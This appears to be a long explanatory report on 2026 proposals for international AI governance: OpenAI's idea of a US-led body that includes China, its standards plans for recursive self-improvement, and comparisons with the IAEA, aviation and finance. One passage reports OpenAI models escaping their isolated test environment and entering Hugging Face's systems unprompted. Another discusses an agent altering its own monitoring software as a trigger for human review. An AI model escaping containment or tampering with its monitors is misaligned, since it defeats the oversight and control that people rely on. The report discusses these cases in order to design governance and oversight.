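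Two other ideas on the list would support the institutes' work. OpenAI proposed a system for companies to report failures and near misses to the authorities. It also wanted governments to prepare for a time when "a narrow set of highly capable models" would require audits before and after release. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, the April paper also called for strengthening CAISI.

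OpenAI presented the network as a tentative proposal. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduced the paper, described all the ideas as "early and exploratory" and invited people to refine or challenge them. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and planned to hold discussions at a new "Workshop" in Washington, due to open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

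Altman (2026) made a stronger statement in *Our principles* on 26 April, three weeks after the paper. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, "international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This implies that the company might pause, which the proposal for a network does not. But Altman did not say who would decide that a problem was solved, so OpenAI could make that decision itself. He also did not limit the "other AGI efforts" to American or allied ones, so the phrase could include a Chinese laboratory.

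### What Lehane told reporters

Lehane spoke on Wednesday 13 May at OpenAI's offices in Washington. Maggie Eastland's report for Bloomberg went online at 5:36 that afternoon, early Thursday morning in Beijing and a few hours before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Nobody appears to have published a transcript of the briefing, and OpenAI does not seem to have issued a document about the proposal that day. Eastland's story is therefore the main evidence of what Lehane said, but it quotes only two of his sentences and otherwise paraphrases him.

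| Subject | Lehane's quoted words | Bloomberg's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The body | "build something up globally" | A global governance mechanism that leads to safer and more resilient AI |
| The United States | None | It has an opportunity to use its lead in AI to create the mechanism, and would lead the body |
| China | "including China, potentially participate" | A member |
| Precedent | None | The body could resemble the IAEA |
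| How to create it | None | One way is to connect CAISI with AI safety institutes abroad |
| Tests in the United States | None | The government should have to evaluate the most advanced models |

Lehane's quoted words are vaguer than the opening of Bloomberg's story. He said there was an opportunity to build "something" in which countries could "potentially" participate, which could mean full membership with a vote, observer status, or just sending in test results. The phrases "led by the U.S." and "a member" are Bloomberg's. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since Eastland was reporting a briefing for journalists and Altman proposed a US-led forum seven weeks later. But they are not detailed enough to show what rights China would have within the body.

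Bloomberg's story called Lehane vice president of global affairs, a title that was probably out of date. Axios, which had interviewed him the day before, called him chief global affairs officer, and he used that title himself two weeks later.

Lehane brought up China in answer to a question about the summit, which makes his remarks look less like the launch of a plan. But OpenAI had invited reporters to its office on the day of a US–China summit and could expect questions about China. Lehane also had a precedent and a method ready. Bloomberg reported that, by his account, OpenAI had already raised in Washington the idea of linking AI safety institutes. It is unclear from the story whether those earlier conversations covered Chinese membership, the part American officials were most likely to reject.

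Lehane's interview with Axios, also at OpenAI's new Washington office, suggests that the global body was not his main message that week. He said that AI companies and the government had become so dependent on each other that they might need "a new public-private hybrid" to manage the relationship. He also said that the companies should share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents, or face a political backlash. Axios's short account does not mention China or an international organisation. It may leave things out, but Axios is unlikely to have omitted an offer to include China in a global AI body just before the summit.

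### Using the American lead

Bloomberg paraphrased Lehane as arguing that the United States could use its lead in AI to create global governance. OpenAI had said since 2024 that democracies should get ahead first and set the rules afterwards, but had not specified when they should turn from building to negotiating. His argument implied that the time had come, or at least that the US lead was already large enough to bargain with.

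A lead gives a country more leverage before others catch up, which favours starting negotiations early. But the Chinese government could decide to wait until its own position is stronger. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, Lehane did not mention anything the United States would offer China in return for joining now, such as access to chips or a promise to accept the same limits itself.

He also said that AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues", though he softened this with "in some level". He was answering a question about a summit where trade was high on the agenda, so he was in effect asking the two governments to treat AI safety separately. There is a good case for this, because a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen threatens both countries, whatever tariffs they charge each other. A safety agreement should be able to survive a trade dispute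 between them.

Separating AI from trade is much harder in practice. American controls on advanced chips are both a trade measure and the main way Washington tries to slow Chinese AI. OpenAI had supported those controls, and Lehane's March 2025 submission to the White House discussed AI partly in terms of the market American companies could capture. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to bring up chips in any talks about safety.

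### The nuclear comparison and the institutes

Bloomberg paraphrased Lehane as saying that the body could resemble the IAEA, which "includes China" and sets global safety standards for nuclear energy to prevent the spread of weapons. This conflates the agency's advisory safety standards with its inspections, and it is unclear from the story whether Lehane or Bloomberg did so. The reported remarks mention standards but not inspections, so Lehane probably had the weaker kind of body in mind, though a one-sentence paraphrase is too little evidence to be sure.

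China's membership in the IAEA supports the idea of including China more than it supports any particular design. It shows that China will join a technical agency alongside the United States and stay for decades, but on terms that exempt its military sites from inspection.

The other part of Lehane's answer was more practical. CAISI and the institutes abroad already have staff, testing methods and relationships with companies, so connecting them would be much faster than negotiating a treaty. OpenAI had been moving towards this approach since Altman suggested linking the institutes in his 2024 op-ed. But the institutes mostly test models and give advice. Governments would still have to negotiate new powers to get anything like nuclear inspection.

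### Government tests in a classified setting

Lehane also said, again in paraphrase, that OpenAI had called for the United States to require government researchers to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models in a classified setting. The proposal concerned American law rather than the global body's powers, and it went further than the voluntary reviews that the Trump administration was then preparing. Lehane was not reported as saying whether the government could stop a release after a bad result, a power that the June blueprint ruled out.

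Classified testing is useful for finding out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the testers need to know how to design one and most of that knowledge is secret.

But secrecy is a problem for a network that includes China. If CAISI discovered in a classified test that an American model could find flaws in the software that runs power grids, the United States would be very reluctant to tell a Chinese institute how it had found out. It could share only whether the model had passed, but the Chinese institute would then have to take the Americans' word for it. The same would be true in reverse. Governments might solve this by agreeing on unclassified tests that any institute could repeat and keeping classified tests within each country. Bloomberg's story does not mention Lehane discussing this problem.

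### The summit in Beijing

Trump had landed in Beijing earlier that Wednesday for the first state visit to China by an American leader in nine years. More than a dozen business leaders travelled with him, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whom the White House added at the last minute. According to Claims Journal, the two sides expected to discuss rare earths, China's purchases of American farm products and the war in Iran, with AI also a key subject. American officials had told reporters they would raise concerns about AI but gave no details.

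Anthropic had made the subject more urgent by announcing that its Mythos model could pose a worldwide cyber risk. Bloomberg reported that the announcement had shaken up White House policymaking on AI. Before the delegation left, officials said they would explore a regular channel of communication with China about AI. The administration was therefore already considering talks with Beijing when Lehane spoke, although such a channel is a much smaller commitment than a global body.

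OpenAI and Anthropic also complained that Chinese developers were unfairly using the outputs of advanced American models to train rival systems. This practice is known as distillation. In simple terms, a developer sends an advanced model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer gets much of the advanced model's skill at a fraction of the cost. The companies said that the copies had fewer guardrails.

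OpenAI accused Chinese companies of taking its work on the same day that it suggested including China in a global safety body. The two positions are compatible, since countries often negotiate with governments whose companies they accuse of copying. Distillation even gives OpenAI a reason to want Chinese developers under common rules, because a copy without safeguards can undo the work of making the original safe. But the complaint also makes cooperation harder, since a company that believes its rivals are copying its models will not want to let those rivals' government examine them closely.

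### Later accounts that changed the proposal

Some reports soon made the proposal sound more definite than it was. On 14 May The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that according to Bloomberg the plan envisioned "a formal multilateral framework" of leading governments. Bloomberg's story does not describe a formal framework. The only route it attributes to Lehane is linking existing testing offices, which could be done without one.

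The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026), a magazine article of 31 May, went further and wrongly credited Bloomberg with the claim that China would be a "co-equal stakeholder". Bloomberg described a US-led body that would include China as a member, and did not quote or paraphrase Lehane as promising China an equal say. Equal status for China would also be hard to reconcile with US leadership of the body.

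The same article lists functions that Bloomberg did not report, including coordinating policy on military uses and providing a permanent channel for dialogue between the United States and China. Bloomberg mentioned a possible channel, but as an idea American officials had for their own talks with Beijing. The article also lists sharing information about risks, which appears in OpenAI's April paper and is a reasonable guess about what Lehane had in mind.

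The error about equality matters because a Chinese official deciding whether to take the offer seriously would want to know if China would be an equal partner. An equal partner can block a standard that would hurt its companies, but an ordinary member of an American-led organisation may have to accept it or leave.

### What the briefing left open

Bloomberg's account does not cover the body's legal basis, how its members would vote, whether it could inspect anything, what would happen to a member that broke the rules, or who would fund it. Lehane's two models, the IAEA and the network of institutes, differ on almost all of these points.

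The IAEA has a statute that governments ratified, a regular budget funded by their compulsory contributions, and the authority to report violators to the UN Security Council. The network is based on a statement of intent and cannot compel anyone, and each member mostly pays for its own institute. Saying that the new body could resemble the IAEA and could grow out of the institutes therefore leaves most of its design undecided.

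Neither the IAEA nor the network of institutes shows how American leadership would work. No single country leads the IAEA, and Britain had coordinated the network since December 2025, so even the modest version of Lehane's idea would have meant persuading Britain to hand over that job or giving the United States a new role above it. In his reported remarks, Lehane also did not say which AI models the body would cover or whether the companies that build them would answer to it directly.

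OpenAI's next statements added few of these details. On 26 May Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress that "strategic compute" was a matter of national security and of "advancing AI built on democratic values around the world". A week later, in its June blueprint, OpenAI argued that the United States was "particularly well positioned to help shape global governance", because its government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in weapons that no company can match. These are good reasons for the United States to do much of the testing, but they do not show why other countries should accept its leadership.

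OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, also from June, was more specific about the body's purpose. It said the company had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of the organisation's goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. Bloomberg's coverage of the briefing had not mentioned any such power.

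## What powers the body would have

Bloomberg's account of the May 2026 briefing does not describe the powers Lehane's global body would have. OpenAI said more over the next four months, in a policy agenda, an op-ed and a UN address by Altman, an essay by Lehane, and a formal proposal for standards. These statements are indirect evidence of what Lehane meant in May, and the later ones are weaker evidence because OpenAI's models and worries both changed over the summer. But they agree well enough to support a fairly confident guess that Lehane had in mind a body that would set standards, compare evidence and pass on warnings, while national governments kept the power to give orders.

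### The June agenda and the G7 offer

The earliest evidence, and probably the best, is the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June, three weeks after the briefing. The agenda covered topics ranging from teenagers' safety to electricity prices. In it, the company supported "a leading role" for the US government in setting common international standards. It also suggested that policymakers begin to consider some "more ambitious ideas", including international bodies that "facilitate coordination around frontier AI risks, safeguards, and security incidents".

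A body that facilitates coordination can hold meetings and circulate reports, but it has no right to enter a laboratory. OpenAI listed such bodies among ideas for the future, separately from its requests to Congress, so it apparently did not consider them urgent.

OpenAI was already helping with the technical groundwork. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it said it had helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn general standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check. Testers in different countries may reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model is dangerous if they give it different tools and amounts of time. OpenAI wanted assessors to disclose these details so that institutions in those countries could trust each other's results. Any stronger system would also need this work, because its inspectors would have to know what to measure.

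OpenAI's rivals wanted something similar. When AI executives met the G7 leaders at Evian in France on 17 June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community". Amodei asked the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the Brookings commentary that quotes these remarks, argues that the companies wanted to avoid different rules in every country. That is a legitimate business concern, but companies that want uniform rules usually want light ones too.

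### Altman's forum

Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It would also make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. Altman hoped the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against the commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing.

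Conditional access is the only part of this plan that would give anyone a strong reason to obey the forum's rules. It resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. A government that relied on American models for its hospitals and tax offices would be reluctant to break the rules and risk losing access.

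The threat would be much less effective against the laboratories. OpenAI cannot lose access to its own models, so to govern OpenAI, a forum would need some other penalty, such as closing foreign markets to it. The threat would also weaken as other models improved. Lehane wrote in September that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach "today's frontier" and become widely available. A country shut out of the forum might then have to use a somewhat older model, a disadvantage it could tolerate.

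The forum could also deny rule-breakers access only if the companies, which own the models, and the US government, which controls exports, agreed to act on its decisions. If the government reserved the right to overrule the forum, for example to supply an ally that had broken the rules, other members would soon notice.

### When development should slow or stop

By September OpenAI was more worried. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay OpenAI published that he had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he called for "extreme caution". On 9 September Lehane cited the essay and wrote that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough.

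He wanted countries to take compatible approaches to testing what models can do, limiting the dangers and keeping people in control, and to agree on "when and how development should slow or stop". He also wanted governments to set shared "safety bars", and any company that could not meet them without slowing its progress to slow down. OpenAI had discussed coordination in the June agenda without mentioning a halt.

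Such a criterion might require a developer to stop enlarging a model once it can do most of a laboratory's research unaided, until outsiders confirm that people can still monitor it. Writing this down would be useful even if nobody could enforce it, because a company considering a pause would know what its rivals were supposed to do, and employees and journalists could tell when a company had gone past the agreed point. But public embarrassment most affects companies that care about their reputation for safety, which are the most likely to pause anyway.

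Lehane explicitly called for binding rules only within the United States, writing that the country "needs mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Internationally, OpenAI would "advocate for compatible international approaches", while the laboratories built their own voluntary standards "with or without government support". He did not propose an international authority that could order a halt.

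Some of the people building these systems also wanted tools for slowing AI development. Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay, signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked only for help developing such tools, not for a body that would use them.

### The standards proposal of 21 September

OpenAI published its most detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the Monday of the UN General Assembly's main week. It proposed "a mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards". It also proposed common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, and argued that the United States should lead.

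According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the work would build on the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting and consult independent experts, academics, and developers of open and closed models. The standards would apply to frontier models, which the institutes would identify by capability benchmarks.

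This list adds Germany and India to the existing network's members and leaves out the European Commission, the only member with legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models. OpenAI may have left the Commission out simply because it isn't a country. Still, a standards effort that ignored it would miss the regulator best placed to make the standards binding. Neither the list nor the network includes China.

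The standards would cover three areas, starting with how to measure progress toward RSI, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. At present each company largely measures itself. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had met the September goal "according to its own metrics". A rival with a different definition of a research intern could report the same achievement a year earlier or later.

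The choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose AI systems do a share *s* of the work in a research project almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then finishes up to 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

- With half the work automated, research runs twice as fast.
- At 90%, it runs ten times as fast.
- At 99%, it runs a hundred times as fast.

If a laboratory reported only the share of its work that was automated, a rise from 90% to 99% would look modest even though its research had become ten times faster. Real projects would speed up less than this, because experiments take time to run however quickly an AI can design them. A good standard would still have to measure the speed of research as well as the amount of automation.

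The standards could also cover human oversight by specifying which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. An obvious candidate would be an AI agent that starts changing the software meant to monitor it. OpenAI warned that careless recursive self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. A reviewer might then approve a change without understanding it, so a rule that requires review also needs some test of whether the reviewer could follow the work.

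Finally, OpenAI wanted common ways to classify, track and report incidents, with shared levels of severity. In one incident that summer, OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, broke out of their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI said the incident was not a direct result of RSI but gave a preview of the risks.

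An international standard is most likely to work for incident reporting, because the victims of an attack have their own reasons to report it and every government wants early warning. The nuclear industry has used a common severity scale, from 0 to 7, since 1990. The country where an accident happens assigns the rating, a weakness that an AI scale would share. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident 4 and took a month to raise the rating to 7. A company that rated its own incidents would have at least as much reason to rate them too low at first.

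OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that national governments would decide whether and how to write them into law. This is the strongest evidence for the modest reading of Lehane's May remarks. In June OpenAI had wanted Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory, but its international plan imposed no duties on anyone.

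The proposal also assumes that the research will continue. In the same post, OpenAI said its first goal included "building an automated AI researcher" and keeping people involved in the process of self-improvement. It opposed fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". The standards are therefore meant to let companies approach RSI carefully, and governments would decide when companies had come too close.

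### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He thought the two main dangers were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. According to Stanciuc, he wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators.

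Verifying compliance goes beyond what OpenAI had proposed two days earlier. A government can verify another country's compliance only if that country has made a commitment and lets outsiders check it. Voluntary standards provide neither, although a country could add both by treaty. Altman may have had such a treaty in mind, or he may only have meant that common tests would make it easier to see who was following the standards.

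He was stricter about what companies should do. He said they should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, and that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He probably meant that a company should not accept such a risk as a normal part of doing business, because taken literally, the statement would stop frontier development, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he told the Council. "We will do so in the future."

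OpenAI developed this idea during the autumn. Five days after the speech, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts.) OpenAI's stated aspiration was for this documentation to become a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In its October blueprint, the company promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" that would combine agreements among laboratories with government measures.

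In a post on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold in a series, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left the exact threshold open. In 2023 its leaders had floated a similar idea, a yearly limit on capability, but they wanted a new international organisation to back it. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

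### What would happen to a dangerous model

Suppose a company in California finishes training a model in March. The company's own tests show that the model can plan and run most of the experiments needed to build its successor, a capability beyond the level the company considers dangerous. The company wants to use the model in its own research immediately and sell it to the public in May.

| | The 2023 agency | US testing as proposed in June 2026 | The September 2026 standards |
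|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | International inspectors, who already track the company's computing power | CAISI, before the public release; certified outside assessors at their next review | Whoever receives the company's measurements, if it shares them |
| Use in the company's own research | The agency can inspect and demand better security; a power to stop the work is not on OpenAI's list | Assessors report their findings to CAISI, which can advise policymakers | Some automated research triggers a human review |
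| Public release in May | The agency can restrict it | The company decides, then publishes the findings and its response | National law decides |
| If the company ignores the rules | Its government would have to make it comply | Penalties for breaking the duties to report and disclose | No penalty unless a government has made the standards law |

The most dangerous period may be the two months before release, when the model is already helping to build the next one. The 2023 plan is strongest in this period, if inspectors have measured the model's capabilities in time. Under the June plan, the company could use the model internally from March, and the periodic assessors might not arrive until summer. The September standards directly address automated research, an advantage over a test tied to release, but they leave the company to act on what it finds.

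The result of CAISI's test in May might also be unclear. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did not explain in the June blueprint what should happen if an evaluation suggests a model is too dangerous to deploy.

The US government has already done more than the blueprint would allow. OpenAI agreed in June to let officials review its models before release under Trump's voluntary order, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. SiliconANGLE reported that within weeks, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government approved. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration,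 knew its requirements.

In the imagined case, a worried official in Washington might well block the May release even if the published rules allowed it. That would give the public some protection, but a foreign government could not predict the decision or appeal against it, and might suspect that the official cared more about American advantage than about safety. Common published standards would help, because other countries could check the decision against them.

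If the laboratory were in another country, CAISI would have no authority over it. The agency proposed in 2023 would have had the same powers there as in California. Under the September plan, oversight of the laboratory would depend entirely on that country's government.

### The objection that voluntary standards are too weak

Brookings urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable. It argued that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Governments that let the companies limit the process to technical questions would appear to be acting while the companies carried on as before.

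This is right about the danger but too harsh on voluntary standards. Companies often follow standards that no law requires, because customers ask for them, insurers charge more without them, or a court may treat a failure to follow them as negligence. Governments are also large customers. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If several governments did this and accepted each other's evaluations, developers would have to submit to the tests or give up a large market, without any new licensing law. This first step would take little effort, and the September plan could easily have included it.

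Purchasing rules and lawsuits work best on products, however. They put little pressure on a company over a model that it never sells.

The rules Brookings wanted to enforce also covered a different subject from the standards OpenAI was proposing. They dealt with how dominant companies treat competitors, including access to computing power and connections for outside developers, with audits to check the companies' conduct. A company could follow all of these rules, which may be good for a market, and still lose control of a model. Governments that took the advice would therefore also need binding rules on safety testing.

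Binding rules also need a way to check compliance. SiliconANGLE pointed out that outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier models, which makes it hard to tell whether a laboratory is following the rules or secretly racing ahead. A law that nobody can check may be worse than a voluntary standard, because it burdens only the honest companies.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out rules for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the rules work, the arrangement shows that outsiders can examine a frontier laboratory without its secrets reaching competitors. But OpenAI chose the assessors and can end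 the arrangement. An international inspectorate would need similar access to companies that would prefer to refuse.

### The reply from aviation and finance

OpenAI answered the enforcement objection by saying that countries already share technical standards in aviation and finance without giving up national authority. The aviation comparison deserves to be taken seriously, since flying is extremely safe and no world government regulates it. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* also said that the United States needed a strong national system before it could lead on international standards.

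In aviation, governments agree on standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and write them into their own laws. A country that departs from a standard must notify the agency, but the agency cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Other countries enforce the standards, because they control their own airports. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA raised the regulator's rating in 2023.

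Brookings cited two useful examples from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks avoid countries on its blacklist. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, not after the 2008 financial crisis, as Brookings says. The crisis led to the committee's third set of rules, Basel III.

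So voluntary international standards can become binding in practice, but AI only partly meets the conditions for this to happen.

Airlines and banks depend on foreign countries more than an AI laboratory does. An airline has to land in other countries and a bank has to send money through other banks, so foreign governments can block them. France can similarly keep out a chatbot that a foreign laboratory wants to sell there. But a laboratory can train a model and use it to build the next one without anything crossing a border. The comparison with airlines and banks therefore works well for products but poorly for internal research, which the September proposal mainly addresses.

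Aviation standards also draw on a century of investigations into why aircraft crash. Researchers have no comparable record for AI systems that conduct research, and they have not yet agreed how to measure RSI. If governments wrote a measure into law too early, companies might optimise for a number that had little to do with safety. This is a good reason to begin with measurement and incident reports, as OpenAI proposed, and to keep the legal duties flexible for a while.

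Time is a more serious problem. Regulators agreed on the main Basel III package in 2010 and gave banks until 2019 to meet it in full. Compliance was uneven. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the European Union's version "materially non-compliant" but could not force it to change. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so governments would need to adopt AI standards several times faster than they adopted Basel III.

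The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on the leading country's tests. The US regulator had let Boeing do much of the certification itself, and foreign authorities largely accepted the result. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the American one did. A network that relied on CAISI to test American models would run the same risk, especially if CAISI depended on the companies for expertise and access. Each government should keep the right to repeat a test and to refuse a model that others have accepted. The September proposal would allow this.

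Grounding an aircraft also ends the immediate danger, and investigators can then find out what went wrong. Governments cannot withdraw a model once it has leaked or its developer has published it, so any decision to stop it has to come during training. Only the laboratory's home country can easily make that decision. For OpenAI that is the United States, where the company has asked Congress to deny federal testers the power to block even a public release.

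## Whether a US-led body could include China

Lehane's idea was a US-led body with China as a member, but he did not say whether either country would have to obey its rules. Leading a body, belonging to it and being bound by its rules are separate matters, and existing organisations combine them in different ways.

| Body | Who leads it? | Is China a member? | Does it bind the United States and China? |
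|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Its president has always been American | Yes | China must meet the conditions of its loans |
| IAEA | No single country | Yes | Inspectors see only the civilian sites each country offers |
| Network of AI institutes | Britain coordinates it | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed | China is the host | Yes, but the United States is not | Its founders have announced no binding rules |
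| The body Lehane described | The United States | Yes | He did not say |

The World Bank is the best evidence that China will join an organisation led by an American. Beijing took up China's seat there in 1980, when the country was poor and wanted loans and advice. As China grew richer, its officials complained that it had too few votes. In 2016 China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, with itself as the largest shareholder, but kept its seat at the World Bank. China will evidently accept American leadership if it benefits from membership, though it also builds an alternative when it thinks its share of power is too small.

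### How Cold War rivals founded the nuclear agency

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. Soviet leaders were unenthusiastic, and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov reasonably objected that spreading civilian reactors would also spread the material for bombs. American diplomats began drafting the agency's statute with a small group of friendly countries, and in 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. That October, 81 countries approved the text.

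Each side got something it wanted. The United States could export reactors and take credit for promoting peaceful nuclear energy, while inspectors checked how buyers used them. The Soviet Union got a secure place on the Board, where the statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and equal standing with the United States in the eyes of developing countries. Neither had to give up any weapons, and most inspections would take place in other countries.

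The United States came closest to leading the International Atomic Energy Agency. The idea for the agency was American, and a former US congressman, Sterling Cole, became its first director general over Soviet objections. But no American has held the post since 1961, and the headquarters are in neutral Austria. For several years, Soviet delegates resisted strong safeguards. They became much more helpful from about 1963, as Moscow began to worry that other countries, especially West Germany, might get the bomb. American leadership got the agency started, but its inspections became effective only after the Soviet Union wanted them to work.

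Accepting obligations was the last step for the United States and the Soviet Union, and those obligations remained limited. Their inspection agreements took effect in 1980 and 1985 respectively, and both were voluntary.

China did not join the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1984. By then it had built its own bomb, and American intelligence had concluded in the early 1980s that it had helped Pakistan towards one. This is a good argument for admitting a capable country early, with modest obligations, and adding more later. However, the nuclear powers took almost thirty years to bring China in, which would be far too slow for AI.

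The IAEA is therefore a fair precedent for a body that the United States starts and China joins, but a poor one for continued US leadership.

### The US government's position

A US-led body needs a US government that wants to lead it, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. On 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global ..." as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the UN transcript, he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress.

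He repeated the point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after Altman's speech there, and said the administration had already made it many times, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). So Lehane would have known the government's position when he spoke to reporters in May. Bloomberg's story, in Claims Journal, said the White House did not immediately comment on his idea and that it was unclear whether the administration would welcome global guidelines that included China.

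On 22 September 2026, after OpenAI published its standards proposal and before Altman appeared at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said, and he promised to keep the lead. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) described the two CEOs' appeals for cooperation as at odds with Trump's position.

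On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). But he also acknowledged some danger, calling the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

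Over fourteen months, the administration changed how it talked about the risks but hardly changed its position on global bodies. It objects to anyone who could give American companies orders. That rules out the agency OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2023, but it does not clearly rule out the weakest version of Lehane's idea, since the United States already belongs to the network of AI institutes, which does not issue orders.

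The administration does seek to lead other countries on technology supply. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an export policy meant to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If the administration expects other countries to adopt American standards along with American chips, it has less need for an international body to write standards.

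### China's own organisation

China's government had a rival proposal before Lehane made his. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

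Those are aims, and Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no inspections, tests or standards that members must meet. Tanner and colleagues reported that experts whom Brookings convened a week later thought the organisation looked more like an exercise in optics than a set of commitments, with no Western signatories and few African ones. By contrast, Britain, France and Germany all joined China's development bank at the start. Still, China signed up 29 governments within a year of proposing the organisation, which is more than OpenAI's proposal has achieved.

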